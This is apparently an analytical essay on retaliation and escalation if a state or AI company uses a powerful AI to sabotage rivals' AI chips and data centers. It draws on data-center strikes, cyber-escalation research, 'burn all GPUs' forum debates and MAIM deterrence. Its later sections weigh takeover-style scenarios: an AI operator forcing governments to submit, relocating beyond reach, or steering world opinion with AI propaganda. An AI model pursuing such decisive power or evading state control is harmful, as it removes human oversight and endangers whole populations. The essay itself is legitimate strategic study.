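The damage has lasted far longer than the first reports suggested. On September 15, AWS said it could not recover customers' data stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three UAE zones. The Bahrain region had gone completely offline in April, when it lost a second zone (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved, some by restoring backups. More than six months after the first strikes, AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and didn't expect to give another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

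For that reason, recovery could take longer than the earlier estimate of about eleven months for the industry to replace a 60% loss of AI chips. That estimate is based only on how fast factories make chips. If the operation also wrecked buildings and power equipment, B would have to repair those first, and it might not want to put expensive new chips into a site that A could hit again.

It is less clear whether any of this was an attack on AI. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) describes the sites as non-AI data centers. But the American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. An Iranian news agency said that Iran struck the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported its enemies' military and intelligence operations. Kahn notes that nobody has established whether the strikes interrupted any military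 computing. There is no sign that any developer was training a frontier model at these sites. Iran wanted to hurt the American military, American companies and the countries that host them, and seems to have had no particular interest in slowing AI research.

The United States was already bombing Iran, so it's hard to identify any response specifically to the loss of the data centers. The UAE and Bahrain had also suffered attacks on much more than Amazon's facilities. Iran later accused the UAE of joining American air strikes on May 7, but even if the UAE did join, it had plenty of other reasons to do so. The clearest consequences were commercial. Amazon told its customers to move to other regions, and the UAE's planned Stargate campus, a huge AI site, is reportedly under review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

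Iran could not easily strike data centers in the United States, so it struck American-owned ones in smaller countries nearby. That makes it more plausible that B would target any computers the operator rented abroad.

### Russia, Ukraine and Yandex

In late September 2026, Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers and equipment belonging to two large telecom companies. One attack, on September 23, cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Russia said Ukraine was using the data centers to support its armed forces.

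Ukraine responded in kind about two weeks later. On the night of October 7, its drones set fire to a data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, that belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. They hit a second Yandex site in Kaluga on October 9 and a third in Vladimir that weekend. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Yandex had only six data centers in the country. Two of the three damaged sites shut down completely, and the third lost part of its equipment.

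President Volodymyr Zelensky presented Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers as retaliation. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters, adding that Russia had attacked Ukraine's data centers and was still doing so. Ukraine also meant the strikes to extend its months-long campaign against infrastructure that big Russian businesses depend on. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, describes them as a new phase of that campaign.

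Russians had trouble using email, ordering taxis and making payments, and some smart home devices stopped working. Yandex hasn't disclosed how many of its cloud business's approximately 64,000 customers lost service. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* reported that repairs would take months and that the disruption also affected people in other countries where Yandex operates. By October 23, Ukrainian drones had also hit a site belonging to Sber, Russia's largest bank, and a server farm of the social network VKontakte. Experts told Euronews that restoring the infrastructure could take months or years (*Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities*, 2026).

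Unlike the Amazon buildings, two of the Yandex sites are known to have done AI work. Sasovo reportedly housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI, and Vladimir housed the third. Yandex has not disclosed whether the strikes damaged them. Any damaged machines will be hard to replace because they run on Nvidia A100 chips, which American export controls keep Russia from buying openly. Kaluga had none of the supercomputers, and the Sber site was still under construction.

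The strikes hit very little computing power, though. When Yandex announced the three supercomputers in 2021, they had 3,776 A100s in total. An A100 does roughly a third as much AI calculation as an H100, so together they were equivalent to about 1,200 H100s. That is a thousandth of what B would lose in variant 2, if B had a stock like China's. The three sites had a combined capacity of 115 megawatts, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 draws. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects the strikes to have very little effect on the global AI race, because Russia is years behind the leaders.

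Russia's first public response to the attack on Yandex was defensive. Its digital development minister called the attack unprecedented and said he was discussing with the Defense Ministry how to protect Yandex's sites. Yandex arranged for competing cloud companies to take some of its customers, and changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes. Russia was already attacking Ukrainian infrastructure, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any later strike was retaliation for the Yandex attack or would have happened anyway.

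The exchange is still the best evidence that a state that loses data centers may attack the attacker's data centers in return. Ukraine retaliated two weeks later against the same kind of target and publicly explained why. It also hit a much larger company than the ones it had lost, and continued striking after the first three attacks.

### Iran's threats against AI data centers

The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Iran had already explicitly threatened the planned Stargate campus. Iran widened the threat in the week of the first Yandex strikes. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, told Iran's state news agency that "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" would be targets if intense fighting resumed. He repeated the threat in an interview with Iran's state broadcaster, which published it as PressTV's *If attacked again, Iran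 will target US tech assets* (2026).

In a CNN interview on November 30, he said Iran would attack the data centers that American companies are building in the Middle East to make American share prices collapse. i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies' data centers if war resumes* (2026) reports his prediction that the resulting crisis would be worse than the Wall Street crash of 1929. He said Iran would "also" target AI data centers this time, which suggests that he didn't regard the earlier targets as AI sites.

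Rezaei's economics seem doubtful. Most AI computing power is in the United States, and unfinished buildings in the Gulf hold few chips, though investors might panic anyway. More importantly, he thinks the threat is worth making. Iran has no frontier AI program for anyone to halt, but it has concluded that the United States now cares enough about AI data centers that threatening them gives Iran leverage. As of early December, Iran had not carried out the threat.

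### What went with restraint and with escalation

| Attack | Did the attacker admit it at the time? | Victim's main response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Yes | Protest, then a larger secret program | Immediate protest |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | No | Protest and denial | Immediate |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | No | Probably cyberattacks on banks and Aramco | About 18 months |
| Natanz, 2021 | Not formally | Enrichment to 60% | 2 days to announce |
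| Israel's attack on Iran, June 2025 | Yes | Twelve days of missiles and drones | Same day |
| US attack on Iran, June 2025 | Yes | 14 missiles at a base with advance warning | Under 2 days |
| US and Israeli attack on Iran, 2026 | Yes | Attacks across the region | Immediate |
| Ukrainian data centers, 2026 | Yes | Drone strikes on Russian data centers | About 2 weeks |

None of the three attacks that nobody openly admitted at the time led to a missile strike in response. Secrecy probably helped, because a leader can more easily do nothing about an attack that the public hasn't heard of or can't pin on anyone. But those attacks also caused no confirmed deaths, so we can't tell how much of the restraint came from secrecy and how much from the lack of deaths. A state may also hold back when an attack is public and deadly. Iraq was too weak and too busy to hit back after the Osirak raid, even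 though Israel boasted of it and eleven people died.

Iran's reply at Al Udeid is the only case in which a state openly used force against a much stronger one and the fighting then ended within a day. Iran needed to respond visibly, the United States was willing to treat the response as sufficient, and Qatar could carry messages. B and A might manage something similar if, for instance, B gave notice and then destroyed an empty data center in A. That would work only if A's leaders accepted the loss and B believed that the operation was over.

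The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because repeated attacks seem to push victims toward stronger responses. In a little over fourteen years, Iran went from hacking banks, to enriching uranium closer to weapons grade, to firing missiles at Israel, to attacking half a dozen of its neighbors. Repetition does not fully explain this escalation, since Iran's missile force also grew and the attacks on Iran became much deadlier. But each new attack made it harder for Iranian leaders to argue that patience would end the attacks. A would have to attack again whenever B rebuilt, so the operation would tend to become a series of strikes even if A had planned only one.

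An ongoing war also makes escalation easier. All the data center strikes described here took place during wars in which both sides were already bombing each other, so adding data centers to the targets was a fairly small step. If B bombed a data center in A during peacetime, it would be starting a war.

The closest parallel to variant 1 is Stuxnet, which did hidden damage and killed no one. B's response might come much later, and B might never admit to it. Variant 3 involves deaths and publicity, both of which accompanied open war in 2025 and 2026. Variant 2 is harder to match to a precedent. It kills no one, which favors restraint, but the damage can't be hidden, and Ukraine responded to the loss of its data centers by destroying Russia's.

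### How different B would be

Most of the victims were weaker than their attackers. Iraq, Syria and Iran could not have won a war with Israel and the United States, and their leaders knew it. None of them had nuclear weapons, whereas B does and might also have a larger economy and army than A.

Russia is a partial exception. It lost part of its small stock of AI computing power in attacks by a weaker, non-nuclear neighbor, and it has not used its nuclear weapons in response. That is mildly reassuring, but Russia's loss was at most a thousandth the size of B's, and its place in the AI race hardly depended on the computing power it lost.

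No victim in these cases lost the basis of its economy or its hope of remaining a great power. After losing Osirak, Iraq still had its oil and its army. Yandex's customers could switch to other cloud providers, and Amazon's could move their workloads to other countries. In variant 2, 60% of the AI chips in B and its ally would fail at once, so customers might have nowhere nearby to move their workloads. B might also think it had permanently lost the most important technology of the century while A kept it.

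The evidence is also thin. Iran was the victim in five of the eight attacks in the table, and Israel took part in most of those five, so they are closer to one long conflict than to five independent tests. Any pattern in the table could easily reflect how Iran responds to attacks rather than how states generally do.

The record also makes retaliation look milder than it would be if states attacked at random, because they have mostly attacked when they expected a bearable response. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, but President Johnson decided against it. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but held back, largely because North Korea could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul with artillery. An operator who trusted a very powerful AI to block any retaliation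 might attack a country that every earlier government would have left alone.

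## How do states usually answer cyberattacks?

A government that accuses another of hacking usually responds with sanctions, criminal charges or the expulsion of diplomats, and almost never with military force. Many researchers who have studied past incidents, surveys and wargames have concluded that cyberattacks seldom lead to armed conflict. State A might find that encouraging if its operation began with a cyberattack, but the attacks these researchers studied were far smaller than the operation would be.

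### Political and economic retaliation

In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published its private emails, apparently to stop the release of a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. President Obama promised to "respond proportionally". Three days after the FBI accused North Korea of the attack, the country's few internet connections failed for several hours. Obama's government never said whether it was responsible. The United States imposed sanctions on three North Korean organizations and ten individuals in January 2015, and charged a North Korean programmer in 2018.

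The United States used more of its options after the SolarWinds spying campaign. In April 2021 it expelled ten Russian diplomats, imposed sanctions on six Russian technology companies and barred American banks from buying new Russian government debt directly. Russia expelled ten Americans in return. The American measures also punished Russia for interfering in the 2020 election, so it's hard to tell how strongly the United States would have responded to the spying alone.

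Albania took the rarer step of breaking off diplomatic relations with Iran in September 2022, and gave Iran's diplomats 24 hours to leave. In July, hackers had disabled Albanian government websites and public services because Albania was hosting a conference with an exiled Iranian opposition group. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* reports that Albania also considered invoking NATO's Article 5. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry two days after Albania broke off relations.

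These measures did not stop the hacking. North Korea released WannaCry less than three years after the Sony attack, and hackers hit Albania's border police within days of the break with Iran. Such measures let a government show its public and its allies that it has responded, with consequences it can tolerate. They seem less effective at changing what the attacker does next.

### What would hurt an AI operator?

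Most of these measures would do little to an operator that already had the world's most powerful AI. The last column of this table is a judgment about the operation, not a record of what happened in the examples.

| Measure | Example | Likely effect on an AI operator |
|---|---|---|
| Public blame | US and Britain accuse Russia of NotPetya, 2018 | Slight, but it helps B to recruit allies |
| Expelling diplomats | US and Russia, 2021 | None on a company; A's government loses some spies |
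| Breaking relations | Albania and Iran, 2022 | Slight, and B loses a channel that it may need |
| Criminal charges | US charges five Chinese army officers, 2014 | Managers can't travel safely |
| Financial sanctions | US and six Russian technology companies, 2021 | Serious for a company that needs foreign money |
| Excluding products | US bans sales of Kaspersky's security software, 2024 | Depends on how much the company sells there |
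| Export limits | China restricts rare earths, 2025 | Slower growth and repairs |

A private company would be more exposed than a government because its managers travel, and B could ask other countries to arrest them. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States, and she couldn't go home for almost three years. China detained two Canadians nine days after her arrest. A might be just as angry if a foreign country arrested the head of its leading AI company, even if A had disowned the company's operation.

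Excluding the company from B's market may not help. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so the Chinese government couldn't punish them by shutting them out. It would need governments in Europe or other large markets to exclude them too.

Export limits look more promising, because developers keep needing new chips and no country makes every part of one. Besides TSMC in Taiwan, the industry relies on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits, and on South Korean companies for much of the memory. If C, which has no nuclear weapons, were one of these places, it might hurt A more by withholding its exports than by fighting.

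A complete embargo on A could let B catch up in AI chips within a year. Suppose A and B had equal stocks before the operation, and B has 40% of its stock left. If B's stock then grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, while the embargo freezes A's, B will match A in about nine months. This is the best case for B, since it assumes that every important supplier joins the embargo, smugglers don't get around it, and A doesn't strike again.

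How much B could withhold depends on which countries are involved. If A were China and B the United States, B would have less left to withhold, because it has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licenses for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, and it could stop granting them. If A were the United States and B China, B could restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, disk drives and chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. After it began requiring export licenses for seven of these metals in April 2025, Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets.

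In October 2025 China announced wider rules covering foreign goods that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Officials were to decide case by case on exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. China then suspended the rules for a year under a trade truce with the United States. Because the rules are already written, China could still use them to retaliate against an American AI operator.

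Sanctions and embargoes could punish A for the operation over months or years, but they wouldn't prevent a second attack, because the operator's AI would keep running on the chips it already had.

### The record of past incidents

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness built the best-known record of hacking between rival states, the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset. They sort operations into espionage, disruption (such as flooding a website with traffic) and degradation (damaging or destroying part of the target's networks). They score the severity of each operation from one to ten.

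In a paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Valeriano and Jensen analyzed 272 cyber operations from 2000 to 2016. Only 89, about a third, drew a cyber response from the victim within a year. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website. Most of the other 35 were American operations against repeated Russian and Chinese hacking. Responses were rarely more severe than the original attack. Attackers won even a temporary political concession in only 11 operations, all of which combined hacking with other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats.

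A later version of the dataset covers 433 incidents up to 2020. The Modern War Institute article reports that 61% were espionage and only 10.7% were degradation, the type closest to the operation. None scored seven or more for severity, the range for sustained damage and deaths on a national scale.

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) reports that no state had answered another's cyberattack with military force by 2020. If the 433 recorded incidents were alike and independent, the absence of military responses would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.7%. But most of the incidents were spying, which states expect. For the 46 or so degradation attacks alone, the upper limit rises to about 6%. No recorded attack was rated above six for severity, so the record sets no upper limit for attacks that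 severe.

The dataset also misses some retaliation. The figure of 89 counts only cyber responses, so a victim that imposed sanctions instead would appear not to have retaliated. Governments keep other responses secret. Healey and Jervis point to reports that President Trump gave the CIA more freedom in 2018 to attack Iranian infrastructure. Later Iranian attacks may have been reprisals for operations the researchers did not know about.

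### Surveys

In an experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how the United States should respond to cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks that did the same damage, such as destroying a power plant. People were much more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider called this gap a firebreak, meaning a break between kinds of conflict that helps keep one from turning into another.

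The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), by Jensen and Valeriano, used a larger simulation. The polling company YouGov asked 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel to advise Green, an imaginary nuclear power in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. Jensen and Valeriano randomly varied whether a cyber incident had started the crisis and whether Green could respond with cyber operations. Only 9.9% of the Americans, 15.8% of the Russians and 5.5% of the Israelis chose to escalate. Among the Americans, 110 chose a show of military force when Green had no cyber options, compared with 66 when it did.

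Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber operations offer states a way out of a crisis. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the US government, objected that this was an extrapolation, because their survey couldn't test whether cyber operations calm a military crisis. Respondents also gave advice only once, when they first heard of the crisis, so the survey can't show what they would have advised after a second or third attack. Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt have since defended the argument with an experimental wargame in *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (2024).

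Other surveys suggest that the firebreak is weaker than it looks. In a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 85% of Americans supported sanctions against countries that launch cyberattacks and 59% supported hacking them back. Only 41% supported airstrikes on the other country's military, but that is still a large share given that the cyberattack was unspecified. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* describes an experiment in which people who saw vivid news coverage of attacks on railways overwhelmingly demanded military retaliation. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) reviews research that found the size of the attack matters too.

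Sukin and Hedgecock also ran an experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026) studied attacks that a state can deny because it used hackers or acted through another group. Compared with attacks that nobody could deny, deniable attacks made the cadets more likely to favor escalation, but the responses they chose were milder.

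They distinguish deniability from uncertainty. B may be sure that A was behind the operation while A goes on denying it, as Russia did when its soldiers appeared in Crimea without insignia in 2014. If the victim does nothing, the attacker learns that it can continue. Responding in kind may not deter an attacker that can easily mount such attacks, so the victim may feel it has to go further. B could face this dilemma if A's government used a company as cover. The cadets' answers suggest that the cover might make B's response less violent without making B any more likely to do nothing.

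### Wargames

Wargame players are more like the people who would decide. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* compared six games that the US Naval War College held from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. The adversary, the players and the severity of the crisis changed from game to game. In five of the six, the American side launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. Players were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to hack the enemy, and some said that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war".

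The American teams were just as restrained when they were the victims. Adversaries launched large cyberattacks in all six games, some with what Schneider calls "nuclear effects in allied countries", and no American team chose to retaliate. The organizers had told the players who was responsible, so doubts about attribution can't explain the restraint. One player said, "this is cyber—it's different psychologically".

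In the sixth game, the leader of the American team took far more risks, attacking domestic and military targets with cyber weapons early and then launching a large conventional offensive. Schneider thinks this shows how much depends on the leader's personality. B's response to the operation could therefore change with an election or a coup, even if nothing else did.

In the more recent CSIS games, by contrast, the players who faced the deadly dam collapse wanted military strikes. These games aren't directly comparable to Schneider's, which covered whole military crises in which the American side had many other reasons to use force. But given the CSIS result, it isn't safe to assume that officials will tolerate any amount of harm from a cyberattack.

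Neither set contains much about China. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes players who took the role of Chinese leaders and preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. That is mildly encouraging for A, but the players may not have chosen as real Chinese leaders would.

### Why victims have held back

One explanation is that cyberattacks haven't done enough harm to be worth a war. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, two American scholars of cyber conflict, called them imperfect tools of escalation. An attacker needs time to prepare, so it may have nothing ready when a crisis begins. The effects are uncertain and often limited. An attack also reveals the weakness it exploits, which the victim can then fix. Few military responses seem proportionate when an attack killed nobody and engineers have already repaired the damage.

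Secrecy probably helps too, as it may have done after Israel's 2007 raid on Syria. Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, describes cyber conflict as mostly a contest between intelligence services, which follow different rules from armies. States spy on one another constantly and rarely go to war over it.

Hacking can even take the place of violence. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump called off airstrikes at the last minute because they might have killed about 150 people. He approved a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond with violence. Healey and Jervis call this "pressure release," meaning that a government can act against its rival without killing anyone.

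Cyberattacks also make poor threats. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, a missile test makes a threat more believable, whereas demonstrating a cyber weapon helps a rival defend against it. Victims therefore seldom receive a clear demand backed by a believable threat of worse attacks, and they have less reason to treat an intrusion as the start of a war.

Lonergan argues in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* that governments should think of cyber operations less as military power than as another way to pursue their aims. She acknowledges that an attack could "temporarily paralyze" whole sectors of an economy, and her case for calm depends a good deal on the paralysis being temporary.

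### Ordinary rivalry and crises

Healey and Jervis accept most of this for calm periods. But they object that the record comes from the decades after the Cold War, when the major powers were avoiding war with one another anyway. Cyberattacks may have stayed limited because conflict between these powers was limited in general.

Healey and Jervis expect cyber operations to become dangerous in three ways. States could start a crisis by hacking targets increasingly important to their rivals. If a crisis began for some other reason, states would accept risks they had previously avoided. And once war seemed likely, each side would want to use its cyber weapons before the other could fix the weaknesses those weapons exploit. Healey and Jervis compare this last danger to the mobilization timetables of 1914, which pushed governments to act before their enemies did.

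The evidence for this is mostly theoretical because the major powers have not recently fought such a war. It does show that states are investing more in cyber conflict. The central American cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. A separate Atlantic Council article similarly concludes that the evidence supports expecting restraint in day-to-day competition, but not in a military crisis.

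A state might also act before any attack took place. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) warns that a victim may find an intruder in its networks during a crisis, mistake spying for preparation for an attack, and strike first. An operator that wanted to disable most of two countries' AI chips would presumably have to prepare, and B could discover the preparations. B would then have a much stronger reason to use force than it would after an attack, because it could still prevent this one.

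Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, sort the arguments into forces that calm a conflict and forces that intensify it. They find that states have attacked one another more and more intensely within cyberspace, but that this had not yet led to armed conflict. They doubt that anyone can confidently predict which forces will be stronger. They also warn about delay. If B takes months to discover that someone has corrupted its training runs, A may see B's response as an unprovoked attack and retaliate.

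The best-known exception to the rule that states don't bomb hackers is an Israeli strike in Gaza in May 2019. Israel said that it had stopped a cyberattack by Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, and had then bombed the building where Hamas's hackers worked. But Hamas had fired hundreds of rockets into Israel that weekend, and Israel was already bombing hundreds of targets in Gaza, in a battle that hadn't started over hacking. The cyberattack was also over before the strike, according to Israel, and Hamas could do little more in return than it was already doing. The strike shows that hackers can become targets during a war, but it provides almost no evidence about whether B would start a war with A because of a cyberattack.

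### Would the operation get the same response?

Past cyberattacks did limited damage. NotPetya, probably the most expensive, cost about $10 billion worldwide by a US government estimate. Variant 2 would destroy about $30 billion of chips in B alone, before counting lost business, and variant 3 would kill people. *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider 2020) ranks cyber operations with only "virtual effect" alongside sanctions and spying, but treats the rank of those with violent, strategic or overt effects as unsettled. Variant 1 belongs with the virtual operations if it spoils a few training runs, but its effects are strategic if it ruins most of B's frontier training, even without physical damage.

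Victims could also usually repair the damage. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. B might recover from variant 1 by repeating its training runs, once it had found the corruption and made sure the operator could no longer interfere. Replacing the chips lost in variant 2 would take far longer, and B would fall further behind in the meantime.

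The largest difference is the effect on the balance of power. No incident in the dataset threatened to settle which country would be strongest. A state that loses secrets this year can steal some back next year, so it can treat hacking as an indefinite contest. A's operation is meant to end that contest while A is ahead. Even a partial operation might do that if A used the delay to build something B could never match. B's leaders might then decide they had to act while they still could, which is the reasoning that worries Healey and Jervis.

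The finding that cyberattacks rarely win concessions offers little reassurance here either, because it concerns attackers who wanted the victim to change its policy. Destroying the chips stops B's program directly, without B's agreement. The operator would need B's cooperation only later, if it wanted B not to rebuild.

Secrecy could still restrain B in variant 1, as it may have restrained Iran after Stuxnet, but the damage in variant 2 would be public immediately. The surveys suggest people are calmer about cyberattacks than about bombs, but nobody knows whether they would see an attack by a very powerful AI as an ordinary cyberattack. They might find it more frightening than a missile. RAND's players were ready to call a deadly cyberattack by China an act of war.

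Much of the evidence also comes from Americans. Schneider suggests that American officials may have held back in her games because they were confident that the United States could absorb a cyberattack and still have its economic and military superiority in reserve. If B were the United States, the operation would attack one source of that confidence, and a weaker B might never have had it.

So the research gives A some reason to expect a restrained response to a small, hidden version of variant 1, but much less reason to expect one in variants 2 and 3, where A can't rely on the long record of victims who did not fight. B would not necessarily go to war over those variants, because it could first use sanctions, embargoes and its own hackers, and it would still fear A's weapons.

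An operator could easily misread that record. Healey and Jervis worry that Kreps and Schneider's result might encourage attacks, because an enemy has less reason to hold back if Americans wouldn't take a surprise cyberattack very seriously, even one that caused death and destruction. An AI company or government that expected nothing worse than sanctions could make the same calculation about an operation to halt rival AI programs.

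## Would governments fight back, give in or accept sabotage as part of the rivalry?

Writers who have considered this kind of operation disagree about how governments would respond. Some expect all governments to treat the operator as an enemy and rebuild what they lost. Others think the world might submit to an operator that looked strong enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, expect states to threaten one another's most dangerous AI projects with sabotage, and think the threat could restrain everyone. These predictions are all conjecture, and each rests on premises that fit some operations much better than others.

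### Resistance

The case for resistance comes mostly from forum discussions of Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs" idea in 2021 and 2022. One commenter argued that every government would consider the successful team an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself. Governments would then rebuild the chip factories and resume AI development, in a more hostile world and probably a faster race. To prevent this, the team would need at least an AI that could defeat every country's armed forces. The team would probably also have to govern, or persuade existing governments to follow its agenda. The commenter doubted that such an AI would be much easier to build safely than a fully aligned one. That would undermine the plan, because a pivotal act was supposed to need only a limited AI.

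Yudkowsky builds much of this objection into his definition of success. He counts destroying GPUs as saving the world only if the result survives the reaction of governments and of everyone who would try to build new chip factories out of the operator's reach. Another participant applied this to Iceland, which would have to prevent anyone from bombing its AI project and keep destroying new chips until humanity had decided what to do next. The attempt would fail if somebody bombed the servers or arrested the researchers.

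The operator's own government might well arrest the team. One commenter expected the nearest authorities to detain the team as soon as it acted, seize the AI and make the team use it for other purposes. Another worried that scientists might come to see AI alignment as the work of dangerous cranks. In that case, the operator would lose outside help with the research it had gained time for, and some of its own staff might turn against it.

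Defenders of the idea replied that the operator might not need military strength. It could use AI-written propaganda to keep governments from becoming hostile, or leave behind a system that kept destroying chips and did little else. The first commenter objected that engineers would find chip designs the system didn't recognize as GPUs, and that an operator able to steer the whole world's opinion would in effect be governing the world.

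The prediction that the victims would rebuild seems right. Iraq expanded its nuclear program after Osirak, and Iran replaced its centrifuges after Stuxnet. It is less clear that every government would become an enemy. A country with no AI program of its own would lose little directly and might privately welcome the setback to the leading programs. Even the victims would have a reason to wait. Each would gain if someone disabled the operator, but whoever struck first would take most of the risk of a counterattack, so each would prefer that another victim do it.

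The operator therefore has to defeat only the militaries that can reach it and whose governments are willing to fight. In an operation against B, though, a single willing government with nuclear weapons might be enough to destroy the operator.

### Submission

The participant who discussed Iceland disagreed, thinking that an overwhelming display of force might well make every government "roll over" for a decade or more. The participant admitted this sounded surprising and preferred a plan that didn't depend on it, but said world powers had sometimes been surprisingly passive and wary of direct conflict.

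In the commenter's extreme example of such a display, the operator moves its team and its AI to the Moon and then melts all the GPUs on Earth. The commenter called the Moon "probably overkill", but the argument relies heavily on it, because nobody can easily retaliate against an operator they can't reach. A company whose computers sit in a known building in A would be much easier to retaliate against.

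History offers precedents for both fighting back and giving in. Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on April 9, 1940. Denmark's government gave up within hours, with German bombers over Copenhagen, while Norway fought for two months and its government continued the war from London. Geography explains much of the difference, since Denmark is small and flat and Norway had mountains and British help, so the size of the threat alone doesn't determine whether a government submits.

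The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is a closer parallel, because one state had a decisive new technology that its rival lacked. Even after seeing what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949. But the United States never told the Soviet government to stop its bomb program or be destroyed, so the period doesn't show what would have happened if it had.

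Before submitting, B's generals would also want to know whether the operator could stop a missile, find a submarine or protect its own data centers. Destroying B's chips wouldn't demonstrate any of these abilities, so an operator that wanted submission might have to do so separately, at the risk of starting the war it hoped to avoid.

B's response would also depend on what the operator demanded. B might tolerate a ban on frontier AI more easily than foreign control of its government, especially if its leaders could present the ban as their own decision. Assad did something similar in 2007 when he denied that he had lost a reactor. B's government could announce that it had paused AI development for safety reasons, which would be much easier after the hidden sabotage of variant 1 than after the public losses of variant 2.

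B would have to keep submitting for ten years, though, and chip designers and military engineers would have a strong incentive to look for a way around the operator. Even if B's government gave in during the first week, the operator would also have to deter every later government of B.

### Would a small protector be enough?

A team could avoid arrest by finding a friendly government. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2021 discussion that he didn't see how a team could realistically get into a position to act, even with the alignment problem solved. But he could more easily imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming an isolated team or making an emergency pact with Singapore.

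Another participant doubted that a government as small as Singapore's would be enough, because major powers would be very tempted to seize the AI and the people who built it. Singapore would also face tremendous legal and diplomatic pressure for destroying a lot of valuable property that belonged to others. The participant thought a partly aligned AI in the hands of a weak government would be in a precarious position. The reply was that threatening Singapore would look much less attractive once it was allied with a "world power" that could find and melt any object.

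That answer gives up the original idea that Singapore would protect the operator. If the AI keeps Singapore safe, the operator is protecting Singapore and has to be able to defend itself against the major powers anyway. The pact might even make things worse, because B would have a much better legal case for using force if Singapore adopted the operation.

B also wouldn't need to use force. Singapore imports more than 90% of its food and gets much of its water through a pipeline from Malaysia. An AI that can melt any object could make other countries sell to Singapore only by threatening them too, and each threat would bring another government into the dispute.

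### The argument for MAIM

In proposing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state racing toward superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, it may be able to dominate them, and if it loses control of the system, the system may threaten everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before either happens. A leader who expects sabotage should then see less point in racing.

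Hendrycks and Khoja add that such sabotage is feasible. Frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. They think a state that began one could quickly turn a lead of months into one its rivals could never close.

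Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and puts a rough probability on each. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur, though he notes that the roles could be reversed and that Russia may have even more reason for sabotage because it can't compete in AI:

- China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence (70%).
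- If so, China would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months (60%).
- If both hold, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgments, and small changes to them matter. If each were ten points higher, the result would be 39%, and if each were ten points lower, 15%. The same figures imply a 17% chance, which Delaney doesn't calculate, that China carries out serious sabotage (42%) and the United States then refuses to back down (40%). Refusal needn't mean war, since the United States might move its AI projects to better protected sites. But on these figures, for every three cases in which the whole theory came true, there would be about two in which serious sabotage failed to win a concession.

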